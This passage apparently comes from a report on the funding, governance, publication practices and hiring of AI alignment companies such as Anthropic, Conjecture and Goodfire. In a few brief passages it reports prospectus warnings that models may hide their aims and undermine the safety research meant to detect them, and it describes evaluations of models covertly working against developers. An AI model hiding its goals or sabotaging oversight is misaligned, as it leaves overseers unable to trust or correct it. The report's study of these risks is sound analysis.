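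Anthropic defends this course in the document that sets out Claude's values. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the document, which describes the company as "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. One reason is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, which outsiders can rarely look inside. The other is that governments and competitors take more notice of a company with a leading model.

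Anthropic's dispute with the US military is some evidence for the argument about influence. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a security risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that courts had split over the designation and that Anthropic was still fighting it in October. A company that depended on one or two customers might not have survived refusing. But Anthropic has also used its influence against regulation. Lansing points out that it opposed a California safety bill in 2024 and later endorsed a much weaker one.

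### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Anthropic's bet depends on the assumption that powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without it. Critics reply that a strong competitor makes the others move faster. When Anthropic releases a better model, OpenAI and Google have to answer it or lose customers, and their answers then put pressure on Anthropic. Each lab can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, even if all of them together are the reason AI is advancing so fast. Some of the criticism comes from inside the company. One Anthropic researcher quit in 2026 with a warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

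The size of Anthropic's effect is unknown because we can't observe what would have happened without it. In 2021 the effect was probably small, because Anthropic had no product and OpenAI had already built GPT-3. A small effect is much harder to believe now. By Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to help build their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down in other ways unless the whole industry does. That may be reasonable for one firm among several, but it leaves little of the original hope that a safety-minded leader could set the industry's pace.

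The research argument has held up better. Anthropic has studied models whose internals outsiders could not have examined, including Claude 3 Sonnet, in which its researchers found millions of features. But this argument supports having access to a frontier model more than selling one. Goodfire, METR and others will get some of the same access under an arrangement to examine OpenAI's models, although OpenAI sets the rules.

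### What the prospectus tells shareholders

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The cover describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. People who buy the ordinary shares therefore have a claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no power over its decisions.

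Y Combinator warns founders that they often lose control of their companies at Series A, so Anthropic's founders are unusual in having kept it through a stock market listing. Whether this protects safety research depends on the founders. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) cites the law professor Ann Lipton, who says the founders and the Trust hold the real power and the public can only choose whether to trust them.

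The section on risks is 69,800 words long, nearly a third of the filing. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that no insurer may be able to cover the damage from a disaster. Nolan also quotes a warning that Anthropic's models increasingly carry out the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The company says its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because newer models are better at hiding their aims.

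This kind of disclosure is meant only to tell investors how they could lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing counts harm to other people only when it might become a cost to Anthropic, and proposes a second document about harm to the public. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety to make Anthropic look like a normal business. A prospectus does have to appeal to buyers, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a duty to the public.

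Anthropic plans to publish a separate report on its mission every year. The first goal in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide freedom to choose how it measures its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). The profit figure it will give shareholders every quarter, by contrast, will follow accounting rules.

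The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, a record for a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Early investors such as Tallinn can now sell their shares on the public market, so they no longer need an exit. The new shareholders also expect a return, and a 10% gain in the first year would add $150 billion to the company's value.

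### The alignment research this money bought

Anthropic paid for its early models with equity, but by the autumn of 2026 its research depended on sales of Claude, which paid for most of what the company did. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that in the first half of the year its operations brought in more cash than they used. The loss of about $80 billion in its filing came mainly from an accounting rule that counts convertible notes as a larger debt when the share price rises.

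Sales on this scale can support a lot of alignment research. One percent of a single quarter's revenue is $168 million, more than Goodfire raised in its Series B. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic was spending almost all its revenue on research and development before the listing, and that its leaders expected the share to fall to 65%. Most of that spending probably goes to building more capable models, so the figure is a poor guide to spending on alignment.

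Anthropic's 2026 experiment with Claude as an alignment researcher shows the kind of research the money can fund. Small companies can copy some of this work, as Coordinal tried to, but they have to pay for access to a strong model, while Anthropic can use its own before anyone else. The experiment dealt with failures that researchers already know how to recognise. The prospectus warns of a harder case, in which a model hides its failures so well that nobody can measure the improvement.

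### Pressure from rivals and computing bills

Anthropic no longer depends on any one investor and can refuse a customer as large as the US government, but it has taken on other obligations. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if sales keep growing very fast, which requires Claude to stay close to the best model available. Mowshowitz considered the third-quarter result disappointing even though revenue grew by 45%.

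This kind of pressure is unlikely to cut Anthropic's alignment budget. Unlike Conjecture, which could not afford to continue its research, Anthropic can easily pay for this work, and it helps the company sell a reliable product. The pressure is more likely to affect what Anthropic does with the findings, because acting on them could be very expensive. Suppose its researchers see signs of deception in a new model and ask for three more months to investigate. If the delay cost 10% of one quarter's sales, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion, eight times everything Goodfire has raised. Analysts might also decide that Anthropic had fallen behind.

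SSI has avoided this problem because it has no release to delay. It still needs enormous computing power and has to convince each new investor that its research is leading to something valuable. If SSI launches the product that Globes described, it will also have customers, and its researchers will find out whether the company can still wait before releasing its work.

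## What sympathetic investors expected and what they could enforce

Anthropic's founders wrote their control into the company's legal documents. The smaller companies have relied more on choosing sympathetic investors, who say they invest out of concern about AI risk as well as for a return. These investors may leave researchers alone for longer, but they can hold a company to its purpose only if they have votes, a board seat or a contract.

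### Conjecture's backers

Conjecture named seven backers in its April 2022 launch post: Sam Bankman-Fried; the Stripe founders, Patrick and John Collison; Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; and Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company said its investors supported its mission, but it quoted none of them. Bankman-Fried's interest was the most visible, because his FTX Future Fund was also giving grants for alignment research.

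People disagree about what the investors heard in private. The anonymous critics of June 2023 wrote that an experienced safety researcher remembered Connor Leahy saying he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. The critics did not name the researcher or give details, so outsiders can't check the story. Conjecture's leaders replied that they could not answer properly because the critics had obscured the details of private conversations. They added that in August 2022 they had discussed their plans with the Future Fund's team and about 15 people who recommended grants for it. They offered to publish the whole exchange if the others agreed.

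Even if the researcher remembered correctly, the investors could compare the private account with a public one. The launch post presented products as the way to pay for alignment research, so anyone who read it knew that research was the priority. By 2024 Conjecture was selling enterprise software, which gave investors who had wanted research more reason to complain than those who had wanted products.

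Neither kind of investor could have done much to change Conjecture's direction. According to the launch post, the founders kept complete control. The critics understood that the founders still had most of the votes in 2023 and that venture investors owned about a third of the company. If the $10 million raised in 2022 bought that third, the investors had valued Conjecture at roughly $30 million. With a third of the votes, they could not replace the founders, make them build a product, or stop them from dropping the interpretability work. The investment agreements are private and may have given investors a veto over a few decisions, such as a sale.

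### Elicit's dormant shareholder

Elicit's 2023 seed investors, led by Fifty Years, also had mixed motives, since only some of them had a background in alignment. Elicit had said the seed money was for its product and team, and the 2025 round was for expanding beyond academia. Both rounds paid for roughly what the company had announced, and any investors who also hoped for alignment research had no public promise to rely on.

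Ought, the charity that sold Elicit its technology, is the shareholder with the clearest duty to a public purpose. But Ought's board expected it to do very little for several years, and most of its staff had gone to work for Elicit. Even a shareholder with a vote needs people with the time and information to question a company's plans. Ought's stake has probably shrunk as well, though its size is not public. If Elicit's $100 million valuation included the new money, the 2025 round cut every earlier holder's percentage by 22% unless they bought more shares.

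### The reasons Goodfire's investors gave

Lightspeed led Goodfire's seed round in August 2024 and explained its investment almost entirely by future demand. In the announcement by Deng, the Lightspeed partner Nnamdi Iregbulem called interpretability a critical layer of the "AI stack", the technologies developers build on. Lightspeed expected governments to require explainable AI and businesses to need clear reasons for what their models did. Goodfire appealed to both kinds of investor. Its announcement cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had suffered at least one bad result from a model's unintended behaviour, and its closing description of the company mentioned catastrophic risks. Juniper Ventures, a fund that specialises in AI safety companies, joined the seed round and the Series B.

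By its Series A in April 2025, Goodfire had attracted more investors with a known interest in AI risk. *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire* (Chesley, 2025) lists Halcyon Ventures, another fund focused on AI safety, and Metaplanet, the investment company of Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first round. Chesley's own firm, Work-Bench, gave a more personal reason for investing, saying it had known Eric Ho for more than seven years and had invested in his recruiting company.

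Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) compares today's AI to a plane with an autopilot that nobody understands. Menlo partner Deedy Das predicted that people would not accept "black boxes" governing their lives. In Goodfire's announcement of the round, Das made the argument in more commercial terms, saying the company would help businesses understand and control their AI systems.

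Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the plainest safety reason for investing in Goodfire. He called interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which he considered essential to developing powerful AI responsibly. According to Menlo Ventures, this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Anthropic was already indirectly connected to Goodfire through the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Menlo and which Menlo had used to make its seed investment. Neither Menlo nor Goodfire disclosed how much Anthropic invested or what rights it received.

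When B Capital explained Goodfire's Series B in February 2026, it cited both safety and demand. *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (Venture Capital Access Online, 2026) quotes B Capital partner Yan-David Erlich, a former executive at Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking machine-learning experiments. Erlich had watched thousands of teams fail to understand why their models behaved as they did, and thought Goodfire could make models "safer and more useful".

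The quotations that investors supplied for these three announcements allow a rough count.

| Investor and round | Safety | Reliability or control | Commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, seed | No | No | Yes, as a layer that developers will need |
| Menlo, Series A | No | Yes | Yes, from businesses |
| Anthropic, Series A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B Capital, Series B | Yes, in one phrase | Yes | Yes, from machine-learning teams |

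Safety appears in two of the four, while reliability and demand each appear in three. No one estimated the size of the market or mentioned catastrophe. Work-Bench also congratulated Goodfire on the Series B, and again gave its long acquaintance with Ho, rather than safety, as its reason for investing.

The quotations don't suggest that safety faded as the rounds grew, since the seed investor did not mention it and the Series B investor did. Goodfire itself had dropped its reference to catastrophic risks by the Series A, but it devoted a section of its Series B post to alignment and called alignment, transparency and reliability "nonnegotiable". It told customers that the same tools would let them design and debug models they could trust. An investor who cared about catastrophe and one who cared only about sales could both think this described what they were funding.

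Press quotations are weak evidence of motive. A fund manager who worries about AI may talk about customers because the fund's own investors expect a return, and one who doesn't worry loses nothing by saying "safer". The investors' rights in the company would be better evidence, but the announcements reveal only the board seat that Das took for Menlo. Lightspeed and B Capital would normally have asked for seats too. Goodfire did not describe any vetoes or voting agreements its investors may have when it announced the funding.

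### How FTX's shares changed hands

When Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, control of its Anthropic shares passed from a sympathetic investor to bankruptcy managers whose job was to raise money for FTX's customers and other creditors. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, FTX had paid $500 million for the shares and held about 7.8% of the company. The managers told the court that they wanted to sell at "the most optimal and appropriate time", and they had good reason to wait, because Amazon and Google had just promised Anthropic billions of dollars.

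In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of the shares to roughly two dozen buyers for $884 million, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid for them. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that a company tied to the Abu Dhabi government was to buy nearly $500 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity over $44 million. DatacenterDynamics reports that the second-largest buyer, at almost $100 million, was Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked. BTW Media also lists as buyers the venture fund HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation, a charity best known for its work on poverty and inequality.

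Some of these buyers may care about AI risk, but the estate had no duty to seek them out. Its duty was to FTX's creditors, many of whom had lost their savings, and few would argue that it should have taken a lower price to protect Anthropic's mission. The sale did Anthropic no obvious harm, because the company had other investors and its founders were in control. A small research company would be more exposed if one investor held a large block of shares or a veto over the next funding round, since whoever bought that stake could use either to demand a quick sale.

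FTX's grants created a different risk. The recipient of a gift from a bankrupt donor may have to return it, because the donor got nothing in exchange that creditors can sell. A company that issued shares at a fair price has a much better defence, since the estate still has the shares. Conjecture, which had sold shares to FTX, could therefore expect to keep the money, but it could not choose who would own the shares.

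What became of Bankman-Fried's stake in Conjecture depends partly on who held it, which neither the launch post nor the company's exchange with its critics makes clear. The post names Bankman-Fried personally, but wealthy investors often buy through a company. If an FTX company owned the shares, they would have gone to the estate, which could have sold them to a new investor or back to Conjecture. If he owned them himself, the government could have sought them after his conviction for fraud in November 2023. In either case, the new holder would have had little power to steer Conjecture against its founders' votes. The greater loss was probably Bankman-Fried's future funding, because Conjecture had just failed to raise a second round from sympathetic investors and could no longer turn to the richest of them.

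### Why early investors lose influence

A sympathetic investor can also lose influence without selling anything. Suppose a small safety fund had put $700,000 into Goodfire's $7 million seed round and received 2% of the company. On the reported valuations, and if these include the new money, the Series A sold 25% of Goodfire and the Series B sold 12%. If the fund bought nothing more, its share would now be

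2% × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.12) = 1.32%

To stay at 2%, it would have had to buy 2% of each later round: $1 million of the Series A and $3 million of the Series B, together nearly six times its original investment. A firm like B Capital, which manages more than $9 billion, can easily afford to keep its percentage. A fund set up to back many young safety companies would have to stop backing most of them to keep its stake in one.

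The fund's influence over vetoes shrinks too. Investors usually share a veto over a sale or new financing, which they exercise by a majority vote of the preferred stock. In this example, the seed investors would together hold 13.2% of Goodfire, the Series A investors 22% and the Series B investors 12%. The fund's 1.32% would give it under 3% of the preferred votes, so the larger investors could approve a sale without its consent.

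Goodfire's status as a public benefit corporation would help the fund only a little. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of such a company for failing to balance its public purpose against profit, but only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. The fund could have sued on its own after the seed round, but from the Series A onwards it would have needed other shareholders to join it. Even when shareholders qualify to sue, courts give directors wide discretion. Customers and members of the public can't sue on these grounds.

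An investor can ask for rights that don't depend on the size of its stake, such as a permanent board seat or a special share that can block a sale. The June 2023 critics of Conjecture proposed a stronger measure, an outside board that would take over the votes. But founders have to agree to such terms early, when they have little time and want simple contracts. The lead investor in a later round can then refuse to invest unless earlier investors give these rights up. If the company is about to run out of cash, the sympathetic investor has to choose between losing the veto and letting the company close.

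### Patience, introductions and a refused sale

Sympathetic investors may be useful even without enforceable rights. They can spend time on an idea before it is a business, as Work-Bench did when its staff worked through possible companies with Ho on a whiteboard. They can also introduce a start-up to people who would not otherwise talk to it. Through the Anthology Fund, Goodfire got to know Anthropic, one of the few companies that both train frontier models and do a lot of interpretability research. Amodei's public support must also have helped the start-up with other investors.

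Investors' patience is harder to attribute to sympathy with a company's mission. Goodfire had deprecated the original version of its first product by the time it announced its Series B, but investors still put in $150 million. B Capital, which led that round, does not specialise in AI safety. The investors could wait because Goodfire had found another way to grow and because investors of every kind were eager to buy into AI. Conjecture raised its money from people it considered supporters of its mission, but a second round largely failed seven or eight months later.

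OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, at a price The Information put above $5 billion, was the first real test of whether a venture-funded alignment company would refuse a sale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. If the report is right, a company with ordinary venture investors gave up a very large and certain gain, which many critics of for-profit research would not have expected.

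"More valuable" could mean more useful to the world or worth more money later, and the investors had financial reasons to accept either meaning. At $5 billion, Series B investors would have made four times their money, well short of the ten times that venture funds hope for. Anthropic had a commercial reason to dislike the sale, since it would have given a leading interpretability team to its main rival. The seed and Series A investors had far more to give up relative to what they had paid, and Menlo's partner sat on the board. The directors' views of the offer are not public. The decision came nine months or less after Goodfire raised $150 million, when it did not need the money. Sympathetic investors would find it much harder to help the founders refuse a lower offer when the company had only a few months' cash left.

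## What the companies published and what they withheld

A company that turns down a buyer still decides how much of its research to share. Other developers can use an alignment finding only if they can read it, and a company with investors and customers has more reasons than a university to keep its findings private.

A company may withhold research because publishing it could cause harm, for example by showing a careless developer how to train a more capable model. It may also want to keep an advantage over its competitors. Or the research may belong to a client, such as a hospital that paid for work on its patients' data. Clients can give permission to publish at any time, and a commercial secret loses its value once competitors catch up. A dangerous finding may have to stay secret for much longer, but the company can let a few trusted researchers check it in the meantime.

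Outsiders often can't tell why a company withheld a finding, because all three reasons can apply at once. Suppose a research company is debugging a customer's language model and discovers how to train such models at half the cost. Publishing the method would speed up AI development, help the company's rivals and breach its contract with the customer. The company could truthfully give whichever reason sounds best, and it might not be able to prove the method is dangerous without revealing it. What the company does with the method is better evidence than its explanation. If it sells the method to anyone who pays, safety is not its main reason for keeping the method private.

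### Conjecture's rules for dangerous findings

Conjecture published its *Information Hazard Policy* in July 2022, less than four months after the company launched. The policy covers only findings that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, such as code or a new technique that trains networks faster. It excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture also wanted to hide its use of, or even its interest in, a technique that someone else had already published, because the news could draw attention to the technique.

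The policy has three levels of secrecy:

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, which may include other alignment organisations | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Everyone | |

Conjecture applied these levels to whole projects or code repositories where it could, because individual ideas are hard to track. Every secret or private project needed a document listing who knew about it and which details they could share more widely.

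Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the infohazard coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. He and the leader of each new project chose its level. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any project that might conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret. Someone who wanted to make an existing project secret had to convince Leahy and, in most cases, the project's leader. Conjecture advised caution about making existing projects secret because trying to hide something can make people more curious about it.

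At Conjecture, a team member who wanted to share a secret with someone else first spoke to the project leader and then gave the rest of the team a chance to object. Leahy settled disagreements and could veto a unanimous choice, although he was meant to do so only if he knew something the team didn't. The company asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who leaked on purpose would lose their job. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would if Leahy was the suspect.

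Leahy and colleagues explained their reasons in a longer version for an online forum. They expected some staff to discover ways of making AI more capable while studying alignment, and they argued that trust does not scale. If each of n people keeps a secret with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks it is

pⁿ

The chance that 30 people all keep a secret is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. Limiting the secret to five people who are each 95% reliable raises the chance from 21% to 77%. But the coordinator belongs to every such group, so every secret depends on the coordinator's reliability.

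Leahy and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy had drawbacks. They thought nearly all ideas are valuable only because they help other people think, and that researchers who don't talk to each other may duplicate work. They also warned that staff who could not discuss their projects might become isolated and so more likely to leak. If someone asked directly, staff were supposed to admit that a policy prevented them from answering and explain why. In most conversations, though, the company advised them to avoid implying that there was anything to hide.

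The company published the rules hoping that other organisations would adopt similar ones, so that staff at different organisations could speak more freely with each other. In their retrospective that November, Leahy and colleagues reported that many people and organisations had expressed support, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy. As far as they knew, only one had adopted such a policy privately. Anthropic has said that it decides case by case and formally reviews difficult cases.

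### Objections to the coordinator's power

One reader of the forum post thought Leahy would find it hard to plan the company's strategy without someone to discuss all the secrets with, and suggested that a second person should know everything. The same reader expected outside reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days. Another pointed out that requiring unanimity makes a secret harder to disclose as more people learn it. If each member is 90% likely to agree, a team of three will agree 73% of the time and a team of ten only 35%. The policy gave examples of dangerous information but no general test for it, so much depended on the judgement of Leahy and the project leaders.

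The anonymous critics of June 2023 were more worried about Leahy's power. They said Conjecture's staff might not know that some of its projects existed, so only Leahy could judge the company's work as a whole. An employee might not know whether the company was adding to the risk from AI. They weren't sure how serious this problem was, given how much Conjecture was actually keeping secret at the time. They also doubted that the policy would survive commercial pressure, because Leahy or a majority of the owners could cancel it.

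They also complained that the policy had kept outsiders from assessing cognitive emulation, Conjecture's plan for AI with predictable limits. They suggested that the company publish more unless it had a specific danger in mind, in which case it should show the details to a few trusted researchers. The policy already allowed this kind of sharing, since Conjecture could have classed the plan as private and named another research group that could see it. By 2024 the company was selling cognitive emulation to businesses, so secrecy would also have protected a product. There is no public evidence that Conjecture used the policy for that purpose, but outsiders could not rule it out.

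In their reply, Conjecture's leaders did not discuss the policy or Leahy's role in it. They said their talks with grantmakers in August 2022 had been a deeper audit than almost any other alignment organisation had gone through. They also offered to debate anyone and to help create a questionnaire for every AI organisation about its plans. A questionnaire might have made it easier to compare organisations' aims. But researchers could not have learned whether cognitive emulation was likely to work from a questionnaire, or from talks held six months before the company announced it.

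### Goodfire's open papers and its platform

Goodfire publishes papers, code and trained autoencoders, and charges for software and expert help. Outsiders have used the published work, for example to test Goodfire's findings about the DNA model Evo 2. Publishing also helps the business, because a good paper shows customers what the company can do.

Goodfire's web page for *Why Larger Models Learn More*, by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, links to the free paper and also advertises Silico, a platform Goodfire sells. The company says developers can use Silico to see what a model has learned, find unwanted behaviour and correct it.

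Goodfire seems to withhold mainly its platform and the client work that neither side has announced. A reader of its paper on hallucinations can learn how the method works, but would probably have to build many of the tools needed to apply it to another model. Goodfire has published an account of its work for Rakuten, but outsiders see only the client projects that both sides are happy to publicise, and these are likely to be the successful ones.

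Published research can also leave out details for no strategic reason. Goodfire didn't say exactly which bacterial species it used in its Evo 2 study, but this looks more like an oversight than an attempt to protect a trade secret.

Goodfire's assessment of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, puts more pressure on Goodfire's habit of publishing. The announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says the primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. It says Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI also lists responsible disclosure periods among the pilot's protocols. In computer security, these give a company time to fix a fault before the person who found it tells the public.

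Apollo Research has described its terms in the same pilot more fully. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

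Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". This right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can adjust how much they trust a report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes what the nonprofit expects to publish from its six weeks at OpenAI. Transluce promises to share its insights with the public as well as with the company.

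Goodfire may have similar rights, but OpenAI's short description of its role is consistent with anything from full reports to an occasional post about methods. The difference comes partly from their tasks. Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which is of obvious public interest. Goodfire's job includes monitoring and debugging training runs. Something it learns there could be confidential to OpenAI, useful for improving Silico, and dangerous if a less careful developer used it. If Goodfire publishes little from the project, outsiders will not know which of these was the reason.

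### Safe Superintelligence and Elicit

Safe Superintelligence was still keeping its research secret in July 2026. It had no customers, so client confidentiality can't explain much of the secrecy, but fear of harm or commercial advantage could. Nvidia saw the research before investing, which fits either explanation, because a company might show either kind of secret to a few people it needed. Conjecture at least told the public what rules it followed and who applied them. If Safe Superintelligence starts selling a product based on its secret work, commercial advantage will become a more likely explanation.

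Elicit's reasons for withholding information look mostly commercial. The research its staff did at the charity Ought remains free, but Elicit now publishes mainly news about its product. Details of how its research agent chooses sources would help a competitor, and the documents that drug companies upload belong to those companies. Little of this information is likely to be dangerous to publish. Elicit probably also has many examples of where a step-by-step system goes wrong on real questions. Alignment researchers could learn from these, but Elicit has little commercial reason to publish them.

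### Counting what came out

Conjecture and Goodfire both keep dated lists of their publications, which allow a rough comparison. The table counts each item on a company's list once, under its listed date, and leaves out one Goodfire item that only summarises another. Goodfire's list is only for research, but Conjecture's *Latest Articles* also has announcements, essays and policy proposals, so a second, narrower count includes only items that examine actual neural networks or their components.

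| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, every item | 23 | 15 | 2 | None listed | None listed |
| Conjecture, studies of networks | 5 | 4 | 0 | None listed | None listed |
| Goodfire, research items | Not founded | Not founded | 2 | 16 | 19 by 7 July |

Conjecture published more items in its first nine months than Goodfire did in all of 2025, and with much less money. Goodfire published far more studies of networks, which made up most of its 16 items that year. Counting only those studies is fairer to Goodfire but leaves out Conjecture's popular "Simulators" post, which reported no experiments.

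The infohazard policy was probably not the main cause of Conjecture's later silence, since 31 of the 40 items on the company's list appeared after it published the policy. The departure of its interpretability researchers and its turn to products seem to explain the decline better, though the new research may also have contained more that Conjecture considered dangerous.

Neither list is a complete record. Conjecture's list omits the long roadmap for cognitive software that Leahy and colleagues published in December 2024. The list does include a 2023 study on removing a model's safeguards that came out of a training programme with support from another organisation, Palisade Research. Goodfire's papers often have outside authors too. *Why Larger Models Learn More* has nine authors, including Christopher Potts of Stanford, so part of the credit belongs to universities.

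Counting also treats very different pieces of work as equal. Cammarata's long essay would add one to Goodfire's 2026 total, the same as a short post. The autoencoders Goodfire released in January 2025 add nothing, because Goodfire announced them on its company blog, not its research list. Yet other researchers can use them directly, which they can't do with most papers.

Even an accurate count of what a company published would not show how much it withheld. Goodfire's 16 items could be nearly everything it learned in 2025 or a small part of it. Most Conjecture employees could not have worked out the proportion at their company either, because it preferred to keep the number of secret projects from anyone who didn't need to know it.

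## Hiring alignment researchers with equity

Much of what a research company learns is known only to its researchers, even if it publishes. A small company hiring people with that knowledge competes with frontier labs that can pay higher salaries. It makes up some of the difference with equity, which nonprofits can't offer. But equity also gives researchers a financial stake in what they find.

### How an option turns into money

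A young company can give its staff shares, but it more often gives them options, which are rights to buy a set number of shares later at a fixed "strike price". US tax rules in effect require the strike price to be at least what the ordinary shares are worth on the day of the grant, so an option pays off only if the company becomes more valuable. Staff earn their options gradually, which is called vesting. On a typical four-year schedule, a quarter vest after one year and the rest vest monthly.

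Suppose a researcher receives options on 0.2% of a company that investors value at $1.25 billion, Goodfire's valuation in February 2026. Exercising all the options would cost $2.5 million. If the options have vested and someone buys the company for $5 billion, the shares are worth $10 million and the researcher gains $7.5 million.

| What happens to the company | Researcher's gain before tax |
|---|---|
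| It fails | Nothing |
| It sells for $1 billion | Nothing, because the shares are worth less than the strike price |
| It sells for $2.5 billion | $2.5 million |
| It sells for $5 billion, after a new round that sold 10% of the company | $6.5 million |
| It sells for $5 billion without issuing more shares | $7.5 million |

Real strike prices are usually lower than this. Appraisers value ordinary shares below the price investors paid, because investors' preferred stock is paid out first in a sale. If the strike price were 40% of the investors' price, the researcher would pay $1 million for the shares and gain $9 million from a $5 billion sale.

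After tax, a Californian paying the top rates would keep roughly half of the $7.5 million. The US taxes one type of option favourably, but only for the first $100,000 of shares that vest each year, valued when the options are granted. In this example $625,000 of shares vest each year, so the US would tax most of the gain as salary.

A researcher who resigns after two years keeps half the options, but many companies give leavers only 90 days to buy the shares. Buying them would cost $1.25 million, plus tax on any gain so far, and they may be impossible to sell for years.

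Some companies let staff sell shares before an exit by holding a tender offer, in which investors buy a limited number at a set price. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

### What researchers earn

Goodfire's *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement written before the Series B, offers $200,000–$400,000 a year plus equity. Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training* (2026) offers more for a senior post running its model training. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* already offered a higher range in January 2026, and Anthropic had raised it again by May. Anthropic advertised a much narrower range for an alignment research post.

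| Post | Advertised salary | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, research scientist | $200,000–$400,000 | Before February 2026 |
| Goodfire, head of training | $400,000–$600,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $315,000–$340,000 | January 2026 |
| Anthropic, interpretability researcher | $315,000–$560,000 | January 2026 |
| Anthropic, interpretability researcher | $350,000–$850,000 | May 2026 |

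Grant-funded researchers can earn much less. The $1 million budget that Ronak Mehta proposed for Coordinal in 2026 left $750,000 for all staff, so its three engineers or researchers would have averaged less than $250,000 each, below the bottom of Anthropic's ranges. That was one proposal from a small team, and better-established nonprofits may pay more.

Going by the January figures, a researcher in the middle of each range would earn about $137,500 a year less at Goodfire than on Anthropic's interpretability team, or $550,000 less over four years. If the options in the example pay $7.5 million in a $5 billion sale and nothing otherwise, the sale needs to be at least 7% likely for their expected value to cover the difference. Against Anthropic's May range, the gap is $300,000 a year and the sale needs to be at least 16% likely. A fund that expects one big success in ten companies might accept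 the first bet but not the second.

Anthropic staff receive equity too, so a startup's offer has to compete with more than a salary. Anthropic's shares became much easier to sell when the company listed on the Nasdaq, although staff at newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before selling. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's expected listing in 2027. Small companies can still offer more room for growth. An option on Goodfire shares pays well if the company's value quadruples to $5 billion, whereas Anthropic would have to reach about $6 trillion to quadruple from its listing price.

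### Who came to Goodfire

Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from companies such as Google and Palantir. In its Series B announcement, the company said staff had left start-ups and nonprofits they had founded, put academic careers on hold, moved to San Francisco and worked for months in a windowless room. It said they did this because they all believed interpretability is the most important technical problem of their generation.

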